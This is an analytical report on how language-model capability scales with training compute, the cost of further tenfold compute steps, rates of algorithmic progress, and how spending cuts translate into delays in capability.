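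They estimated b at 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 10% has odds of 0.111 (1 to 9). Multiplying by 2.2 raises the odds to 0.245, which corresponds to a score of 0.245/1.245, or about 20%. The next table repeats this calculation for other starting scores and includes the slopes that Mertens and colleagues found when they took only the ten major developers and split those developers' 122 models at the median compute.

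| Score before | After one step, all models (b = 0.79) | Smaller models of major developers (b = 1.10) | Larger models of major developers (b = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 75% | 62% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 94% |

These scores are corrected for guessing. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a corrected score of 50% is a raw score of about 55%. Denain's 12 points are about the same size on this scale, since a raw rise from 40% to 52% on a test with four options adds 0.81 to the guess-corrected log-odds. Different benchmarks can have different slopes, so the agreement is partly luck.

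The gap between the last two columns matters because questions about the cost of progress usually concern the largest models. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds less than half as much for large models as for small ones. Errors in the compute figures could explain part of this gap. Random errors spread the points out horizontally, which flattens the fitted line, and the figures for large closed models are the least reliable in the data. Mertens and colleagues took those figures from the website lifearchitect.ai, whose numbers are estimates. The data also contain less information than the number of models suggests, because 770 of the leaderboard models are versions of 211 base models, and versions of the same base model have nearly the same compute.

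### How much of the frontier comes from scale

Mertens and colleagues also used their equation to estimate how much of the best models' performance came from compute. Their estimate is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. These shares depend on what amount of compute one treats as zero, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret than either share alone.

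Llama 2 scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 tenfold steps. At 0.79 per step, compute alone accounts for a gain of 2.9, which is more than the whole difference. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between the two companies adds 0.3. The remainder is −1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

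This result depends heavily on the estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with 10^27.6 FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the lifearchitect.ai numbers, which makes DeepSeek V3 the top model, and compute was again the largest contributor, at 1.5. But that check is hard to rely on because its printed components add up to 1.2, its printed total is 2.5, and the two scores imply a gain of 1.8.

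The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't include the compute they use to do so. When the researchers added ten of them, including o1, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Compute explains much less of the difference in scores between models in general, accounting for 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. The top models of the two periods are thousands of times apart in compute, but most pairs of models are much closer, so other differences matter more. Even within the same company, and after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That is 1.6 tenfold steps, enough to separate a score of 50% from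 one of 78%. On MATH Level 5 the factor is 186. Comparing any two models is therefore a poor way to estimate b, and even a few dozen models may be too few.

### The best score at a given level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) handles the spread in efficiency differently, by estimating the score that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. This is probably closer to what a leading company could expect from a bigger budget, because weak or badly tuned models have little influence on the result. The paper is also more recent and covers about 7,000 model versions, some released as late as March 2026.

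On each of six benchmarks, this upper edge follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it is estimated at 42% on GPQA, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro. Each curve has its own floor and ceiling, so it has no single slope in log-odds that we could compare with 0.79.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the curves move over time, which bears on the bias from better methods. They fitted a curve to the models of one period and measured what share of the next period's models scored above it. If newer methods got more out of the same compute, more of the new models than expected would score above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. The old curves also held up as upper limits for most of the models that the team itself evaluated, all released between April 2024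 and March 2026.

MATH Level 5 was the main exception. Its curve kept rising, mostly at the high-compute end, so a slope fitted to maths scores from several years mixes the effect of compute with that of better training. Further training after the main run also makes a large difference in mathematics, whereas on MMLU-Pro base models already score close to the upper edge.

In the regression, shared progress over the whole window was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, but nearly all of that gain came between the first and second periods. The period effects are 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for the months after, which fits with the stable curve on MMLU-Pro.

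### Comparing sizes within one family

Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same methods and data and release them together. Comparing these sizes comes closest to the ideal experiment, because they share a developer and a release date. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because compute has grown while methods have improved across the industry, making their effects hard to separate.

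They had enough data for three model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. For each family, they fitted a line relating capability, measured on their paper's index, to the natural logarithm of training compute. The average slope was 0.168 index units per unit of that logarithm. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 2.303 to the logarithm, so this report's b is about 0.39 index units per tenfold increase.

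| Family | Slope per unit of natural logarithm | Slope per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

A tenfold increase in compute, with no change in methods, covers a little over a third of the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this index. It also multiplies a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, by about 4 (between 2.8 and 5.5, depending on the model family). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper, reports that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

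Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for such an important number. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 than of the other two, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The choice of slope also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods, so a lower b makes algorithmic progress look faster. Although b cancels out of the formula for a delay, an error in b can still affect the calculated delay through the estimate of algorithmic progress.

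Comparing models within a family also introduces a bias. Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion. Those are roughly 1,900, 210 and 39 tokens per parameter, while the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is around 20. The larger models therefore use their compute more efficiently as well as having more of it, which should make the measured slope steeper than it would be for a developer that keeps parameters and tokens in balance. This makes the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 harder to explain.

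Epoch AI's scores allow a smaller version of the same comparison. Training Llama 3-70B took 11 times as much compute as training Llama 3-8B. The larger model scored 38% against 30% on GPQA Diamond and 22% against 8% on MATH Level 5, which is a gain of about 8 and 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. Both gains are below the 12 and 17 points that Denain found across models, as we would expect if the trends across models include some of the benefit of newer methods. But each GPQA score has a listed uncertainty of about 4 points, so one pair of models isn't enough to confirm this.

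### Following the frontier over time

The last approach divides the yearly improvement of the best models by the yearly growth in training compute, measured in tenfold steps, so it doesn't need a compute figure for each model. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the models that use the most is growing about fivefold a year. Fivefold is 0.70 of a tenfold step, so the result is 14/0.70, or 20 points per tenfold step.

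That is too high as an estimate of b, because it credits compute with all the progress that better methods brought. With g for the yearly growth in compute and h for better methods, as before, dividing the yearly gain of b·log10(g·h) by log10(g) gives

naive slope = b·(1 + log10(h)/log10(g))

With the earlier example of g = 4 and h = 3, the naive slope is 1.8 times the true one.

The data from Ho and colleagues show a similar gap. The frontier rises 0.55 units a year on their index. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is 0.79 units per tenfold step, about twice the 0.39 they found within families. (The match with the 0.79 from MMLU-Pro is a coincidence, since the units are different.) Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year to better methods.

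We can also roughly estimate the within-family slope, b, in points on the public ECI by using models that appear on both scales. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3 are 0.35 units apart in the paper and 10.4 points apart on the public index, so one unit corresponds to about 30 points and b is about 12 points. Using o1 and o3 instead gives about 7 points, and both estimates are well below 20.

The naive slope also depends on which models count as the frontier. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, which would make the slope about 9. Some of the difference between non-reasoning models and the full frontier comes from better methods, and some from compute that training compute figures may leave out, such as the extra inference compute reasoning models use on each question.

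### When the slope changes and when compute goes uncounted

All these estimates treat b as fixed. Ord saw no sign that better methods had changed it for language models, but there is some evidence that they have. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. An advantage that grows this quickly implies that the transformer's slope is at least 1.4 times as steep.

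The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho is wary of extending the result by five tenfold steps to the scale of modern models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more firmly that a model with a fixed slope is wrong, because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. Mertens and colleagues tested directly whether the slope had changed. They estimated it at 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, but the increases were smaller than their standard errors, so the data are consistent with either no change or a fairly large one.

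If the slope has been rising, an estimate based on several years of models will be too low for current methods. A spending cut would then reduce capability by more than the formula predicts with the older slope, because the newest methods would lose some of their advantage at the smaller scale.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem because analysts usually count only the small model's compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such models perform better than their recorded compute would suggest, which flattens the line and makes b too low. Synthetic training data can have the same effect when a larger model generates it. This may partly explain why Microsoft, whose small Phi models rely on such data, comes out 60 times as efficient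 as small developers in the regression, while DeepSeek comes out only 2.3 times as efficient.

Developers also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. This makes b too high as a measure of general capability if the companies with the most compute do it more than others, and too low if smaller developers do it more. Ho guesses that training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

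### Standard deviations of human ability

Most readers can't judge how large a step is from index units or log-odds. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a human scale instead. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model by about 1 to 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. One standard deviation takes a median professional to the 84th percentile, and a second takes them to the 98th. In a field of 2 million people, they would move from rank 1,000,000 to about 300,000 and then to about 50,000.

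Part of his evidence comes from exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 tenfold steps in effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per step. He also finds gains of about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, on competitive programming and the AIME. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and he guesses that the ratio between o1 and o1-preview was the same.

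Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and says the estimate has "huge error bars". He got higher figures from other comparisons: 2 to 4 standard deviations per step from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and perhaps 2 to 6 from the relation between human brain size and IQ. He gives these less weight than the record of language models, though the brain comparison raises his best guess somewhat. He also expects the rule to overestimate the rate of progress near the top of the human range.

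The measure gives a feel for the size of a step, but it's too rough to estimate what one costs. People who sit the SAT are a different population from the members of a profession, so the standard deviations aren't the same size. The gains from o1 to o3 come from more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and Greenblatt's tenfold steps there refer only to that stage. His rule also assumes that developers use part of each step's extra compute to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

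### Missing compute figures for 2026 models

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no developer has published the training compute of a closed frontier model released in 2026, so outsiders cannot accurately plot these models' capability against compute. The recent models in Zhang and colleagues' data are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Slopes for the largest closed models are therefore based on earlier generations and outside estimates.

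Outsiders can estimate training compute quite well when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens. They can apply the 6·N·D rule and check the result against details of the hardware. Epoch AI's two estimates for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, one from each method, are 1.8×10^25 and 1.9×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI published much less about GPT-4, and the 90% interval for its compute runs from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is more than 5 times the bottom, which corresponds to about 9 points on GPQA Diamond at Denain's slope.

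Errors of this size matter most when we compare only a few models. Suppose one closed model scores 12 points higher than another and we believe it used ten times the compute. The slope is 17 points per tenfold increase if the true ratio was 5, and 9 points if it was 20. Estimates for recent models are even less certain, because developers publish little about the compute they spend on training after the main run. A company could fill much of this gap by publishing the compute and scores of the smaller models it trains while preparing a large one.

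## Pricing the next step

To turn a slope into a price, we need to know how much compute a dollar buys and how far better methods reduce the compute required. A gain of ΔK multiplies the compute requirement by 10^(ΔK/b), and the cost of the run is then

cost = C / (F·m)

C is the compute the run would need with today's methods, F is the number of FLOP per dollar, and m is the efficiency gained from better methods since today. Suppose a developer's latest run cost S, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of f each year, and methods improve by a factor of h. A step of ΔK taken t years from now costs

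cost = S·10^(ΔK/b) / (f·h)^t

The slope sits in an exponent, so a modest error in it can change the price greatly. Suppose a developer whose last run cost $500 million wants another jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 1.05 units on the index that Ho and colleagues built. At their average slope of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, the jump needs about 500 times the compute and costs roughly $250 billion at today's prices. The jump would cost about $100 billion at the slope they found for LLaMA 2 (0.46) and about $3 trillion at the slope for LLaMA 3.1 (0.28).

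### Three steps from a $500 million run

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier training runs already cost about $500 million in compute alone. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, such a run uses 5×10^26 FLOP. Each step here is a tenfold increase in effective compute. At the average slope within model families, one step adds about 12 points to a model's score on the public ECI and multiplies its time horizon by about 4.

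If prices and methods stay fixed, the first step takes 5×10^27 FLOP and costs $5 billion, the second costs $50 billion, and the third costs $500 billion. If instead FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year, then after one year the first step takes 1.7×10^27 FLOP. A dollar then buys 1.4×10^18 FLOP, so the step costs $1.2 billion.

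| Run | Prices and methods frozen | One step a year | One step every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| First step | $5 billion | $1.2 billion | $580 million |
| Second step | $50 billion | $2.8 billion | $675 million |
| Third step | $500 billion | $6.7 billion | $785 million |

A developer who never raised the budget could still take a step about every 19 months, because the cost of a given step falls by a factor of 4.2 each year and 4.2^1.6 is roughly 10. The first step costs $5 billion today, but would cost $1.2 billion in a year and $500 million in 19 months.

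This assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate however slowly developers scale up, which may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing. It also suggests, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up, and might find methods that suit small runs if they had to. The assumption matters most for the last column of the table, because operations per run only about double with each step there.

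### What counts as the cost of a model

Published figures for the same model can differ by a factor of 20 because they cover different things. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made the most careful attempt to separate them. Their preferred figure is amortised, meaning that it charges a training run only for the value that the chips lose while the run is using them. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves it at 72% of its purchase price after one year. For runs of a few months, they use the approximation

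amortised cost = value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × years of use

where 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. As an invented example, a new chip that costs $30,000 with its share of the servers and network, and that runs for 90 days, adds about $2,400 to the bill, or 8% of its price. On average, the chips themselves account for 44% of the amortised hardware and energy cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

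For GPT-4, the choice of definition makes this much difference:

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run only | $40 million |
| Amortised hardware, experiments and final run | $90 million |
| The same, plus energy and research staff | roughly $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The third row is a calculation from the finding that hardware made up 47–64% of the full development cost of four models, GPT-4 among them. Research staff made up 29–49% once Cottier and colleagues counted their shares in the company, and energy only 2–6%. None of the rows includes the data centre building or the price of acquiring training data. (Renting the same chips from a cloud provider would cost about twice the amortised figure on average, though a large developer probably pays less than the list price.)

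Experiments and failed runs are the hardest part to estimate. Cottier and colleagues inferred from developers' disclosures about a few older models that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The ratio looks much higher for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research, some of it presumably for later models. At that ten-to-one ratio, a $1.2 billion final run would imply a research and development compute budget of about $12 billion.

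The purchase price is the best guide to who can attempt the next step. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, costs $3–5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre close to $40 billion. The amortised cost is better for judging whether a step pays, because the chips are still useful after the training run.

### How training costs have grown

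*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses training cost figures from Epoch AI's database of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Across 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out, Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. But in 2024 Amodei predicted runs of close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years.

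Costs have so far grown more slowly than either forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of current training runs at $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion. Using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, after inflation. That is a 2.0-fold increase per year over 40 months, whereas the 2.4-fold trend would have produced a total increase of about 18-fold. The most expensive run may have cost more than this, because developers of the newest closed models don't publish their compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* also reports hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 models and projects $1–3 billion for late 2027, but it relies partly on a consultancy's web page, so it adds little independent evidence.

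The next generation's range of $1–10 billion is wide enough to include both the $1.2 billion and the $5 billion in the example.

Purchase costs may soon have to rise faster than they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading system has grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $200 billion by 2030. But part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and if runs keep lengthening at the current rate, the largest would last 16 months by 2030, longer than is efficient. When developers stop lengthening their runs, they'll have to expand their clusters faster to keep training compute growing 4–5-fold a year.

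### How fast the price falls

The estimates of f are close together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Epoch AI for a figure of about 1.3 a year, the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use corresponds to 1.38, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes 1.4. A rough check gives a higher figure. GPT-4 used 5,000 times the compute of GPT-2 and cost about 820 times as much, so a dollar bought 6 times as many operations four years later, a factor of nearly 1.6 a year. Some of the extra gain may come from switching to less precise number formats, which Cottier and colleagues' rate excludes.

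Estimates of h range from about 3 to about 60. The low estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, which covers 2012 to 2023. The high estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Yearly rate | Estimate | Range | What it measures |
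|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (f) | 1.4 | 1.3–1.4 | AI chips at purchase prices |
| Algorithmic progress (h): 2024 study | 3 | 1.5–64 | Main training run only |
| h: Mertens and colleagues | 3–3.5 | not given | Progress common to all developers |
| h: Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1–50 | Progress among the most capable models |
| h: Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | All training, including later stages |
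| h: MIRI | 16–60 | 2–200 | Catching up with a level already reached |

The yearly rate in the row for Mertens and colleagues is based on a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024. On MATH Level 5, the gain over the same period was 11-fold, or about 4-fold a year. MIRI's row gives a range around an overall guess of 20.

Much of the spread comes from measuring two different things, catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a developer reach a capability that no model has yet. Catching up is usually easier, because a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5, but the compute of the smallest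 model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Over the roughly two years of data, those declines amount to yearly factors of about 6 and 60.

MIRI measured catch-up directly. Its analysis takes a series of scores on a composite index, tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each one, and fits a line to the decline. The estimated declines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year because some lines are based on very few models. The median is 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of each line is 57-fold. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. The author reran the analysis without those two, which lowered the weighted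 average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 is e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly gain in index units that they attribute to better methods and 0.168 is the slope. The slope affects this estimate twice, because a lower slope raises the yearly gain, as noted earlier, and also makes each unit of gain equivalent to more compute. This is why their three model families give estimates from 1 to 50. Statistical estimates of this kind may also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill has criticized Ho's work by arguing that this assumption could make the growth rate look up to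 nine times too fast.

The gain from better methods also depends on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the comparison of transformers with LSTMs described earlier, estimates a 22,000-fold gain over a decade (2.7-fold a year). For a small run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same decade may have been only 20-fold (1.35-fold a year), less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver.

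Catch-up rates don't apply to the next step at the frontier, because there is no stronger model to learn from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3x and 4x a year: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, Amodei's guess of 4x, and a figure of 3x from the falling prices of open models. The last figure reflects the cost of using models, not training them, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Still, 3x is a reasonable default, with 10x as a high case if later stages of training have improved as quickly as Ho suspects.

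We should choose h and b together, though, because they have to reproduce the recent trend, in which the best models gain about 14 ECI points a year while training compute grows fivefold. If b is 12 points, h has to be about 3, and if b is 8, h has to be about 11. Starting from a $500 million run, a 12-point step would cost $5 billion today with the first pair of values and $16 billion with the second. A year from now, the same step would cost $1.2 billion with the first pair and $1 billion with the second. So if the recent trend continues, we can predict the cost of a typical year's progress much more accurately than we can estimate either b or h.

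### A price ladder from 2023

Lists of this kind have a history. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put dollar prices on AI's ability to write working programs. OpenAI had published a curve that related training compute to success on 23 short programming problems. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, converted the compute axis into dollars and extended the curve:

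| Training cost | Programs that work | Gain per tenfold step | Gain in log-odds per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | – | – |
| $100 million | 75% | 10 points | 0.48 |
| $1 billion | 80% | 5 points | 0.29 |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 3.3 points | 0.27 |

The last two columns are calculated from Lohn's rounded figures. The gain per step falls by two-thirds in percentage points but by less than half in log-odds, and the log-odds gain hardly falls at all after $1 billion. Part of the apparent slowdown therefore comes from the percentage scale.

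Lohn pointed out that the ladder was already out of date as a forecast of pass rates when it appeared. Other developers had reached 94.4% on the full set of problems by using GPT-4 more cleverly, a score that would have cost over a quadrillion dollars to reach by scaling alone. Later models don't test the ladder's claim about adding compute with the same methods, because their developers changed both the compute and the methods. Lohn also saw signs that compute growth was slowing among the largest models and thought diminishing returns were the likely reason. The slowdown seems not to have lasted, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts growth at about fivefold a year.

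Reading the frozen column of a price table as a prediction leads to errors, as the ladder shows. Lohn didn't conclude that further spending would be wasted, since a small improvement might make a model good enough for some valuable task.

### Whether the next step is worth its price

Altman and Ord both allow that value may grow much faster than capability. How fast it must grow to outpace costs depends on how quickly a developer takes the steps. Let v be the factor by which a model's earnings rise with each tenfold step in effective compute. If prices and methods are frozen, costs rise tenfold per step, so v must exceed 10. If prices fall and methods improve at the default rates, and the developer takes one step a year, costs rise only 2.4-fold per step, so v must exceed only 2.4.

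Suppose the $500 million model earns $1 billion over its life and each step triples that. The next three models earn $3 billion, $9 billion and $27 billion. Against frozen costs of $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion, every one of them loses money. Against $1.2 billion, $2.8 billion and $6.7 billion, every one makes a growing profit. Altman's claim that value is "super-exponential" is therefore much stronger than a developer needs. (These costs cover only the final run, so research and the cost of serving customers would have to come out of the same earnings.)

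But a developer can charge only for what its model does better than a cheaper one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that diminishing returns will shrink this advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better methods (2.8). Using the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 for α, the gap in loss after t years is

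gap = R·[(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

where R is the reducible loss that both start with. The first term is the meek developer's remaining loss and the second is the frontier developer's. Both shrink towards zero, so the gap has to close eventually. It peaks after 3.3 years at 24% of R, then falls to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. By the tenth year, the frontier developer is spending $336 million for that 10%.

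The result depends on using loss as the measure. If capability instead follows K = a + b·log10(C), the frontier developer's lead after t years is b·t·log10(3.57), which grows every year. At 12 ECI points per tenfold step, it grows by 6.6 points a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes and "mighty" if it doesn't. The paper proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided its growth is reasonably regular. Benchmark percentages and loss are therefore meek, while log-odds, the ECI and time horizon, as usually modelled, are mighty.

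Both kinds of measure often describe the same skill. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Success can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve this engineer almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always gain from a better model. Reliability can also be measured both ways. Cheap models will reach 99%, if that is good enough. But if each further halving of the error rate is worth as much as the last, expensive models never lose their lead, although each halving takes about 90 times the compute (about 50 with the corrected Chinchilla exponent).

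Even on a meek measure, the frontier developer may earn enough to cover its costs before others catch up. It seems to have little time, since cheaper open models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year. At MIRI's catch-up rates, and with chips improving as well, a capability that took a $500 million training run would take a $6–22 million run a year later. The follower also saves most of the research costs because, as Epoch AI points out, a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the exploration. By then the leader may have reached the next level of capability, so its business depends on customers who will pay for the newest level and keep upgrading.

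The evidence is mixed on whether they'll have reason to. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap was steady or widening. Their argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and the researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by practising tasks or from data they generate themselves. In competitive settings, such as trading or cyberattack and defence, a tiny lead could be worth a great deal, and loss wouldn't measure that value.

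Revenue is a more direct test of the argument than any benchmark, because it measures what people pay for the difference in capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has so far grown quickly enough to justify the rising cost of compute. If that changed, developers would have less reason to keep multiplying their budgets, and the gap in compute between them and everyone else might begin to shrink.

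## From a one-time spending cut to a delay

If revenue disappointed investors, developers would have less money for compute than planned, and each new level of capability would arrive later. The easiest case to calculate is a one-time cut, in which compute falls by a fixed percentage below its planned path and then grows at the old rate.

A developer that doubles its computing power every six months and loses half of it on 1 January is left with the amount it had the previous July. By the next July it is back to its level before the cut, but without the cut it would have had twice as much, so it stays six months behind. Losing 75% removes two doublings, which means a delay of one year.

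### The formula

Let q be the fraction of compute that the developer loses, and G the factor by which compute grows each year. Starting from C0, the planned path is C0·G^t and the path after the cut is (1 − q)·C0·G^t. The delay T, as before, is the extra time that makes the two equal:

(1 − q)·C0·G^(t+T) = C0·G^t

Dividing both sides by C0·G^t and rearranging gives G^T = 1/(1 − q), so

T = ln(1/(1 − q)) / ln(G)

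with T in years. The date t has dropped out, which means that every later level of compute arrives late by the same amount.

The right value of G depends on what happens to algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold. A developer whose methods keep improving on schedule catches up at that rate, so G is 15. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a cut could slow them down too. If each improvement in methods arrives as late as the compute does, the whole path moves back together. The delay then depends on compute alone, and G is 5. (The next section looks at how much methods really depend on compute for experiments.)

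The table shows both cases. The missing capability assumes 12 ECI points per tenfold step, the approximate slope within model families.

| Cut in compute | Delay, methods on schedule | ECI points missing | Delay, methods equally late | ECI points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 months | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.1 months | 3.6 | 5.2 months | 6.1 |
| 90% | 10 months | 12 | 17 months | 20 |

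The delay grows faster than the cut. Raising the cut from 50% to 90% more than triples the delay, because it leaves the developer with a tenth of its planned compute instead of half.

The 5.2-month delay in the middle row also builds up over time. On the day after the cut, researchers have lost no knowledge, so the developer is only 3.1 months behind. The other 2.1 months accumulate as later improvements arrive late.

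If methods do stay on schedule, the delay depends somewhat on how fast they improve. Halving compute causes a delay of 2.9 months at the 3.5-fold yearly rate that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates, and 2.1 months at a tenfold rate.

### Why the slope doesn't affect the delay

When returns diminish sharply, a spending cut causes only a small loss of capability, because the last few billion dollars added so little. But the small loss doesn't make the delay short, because a developer with poor returns also needs longer to regain each lost point.

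In the logarithmic formula, the delay is the capability lost to the cut divided by the yearly gain:

T = b·log10(1/(1 − q)) / (b·log10(G))

The slope b cancels out of the delay. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, halving compute lowers capability by 3.6 points while the frontier gains 14.1 points a year, so the delay is 3.1 months. If the slope were 24 points, the loss would be 7.2 points and the yearly gain 28.2, and the delay would still be 3.1 months.

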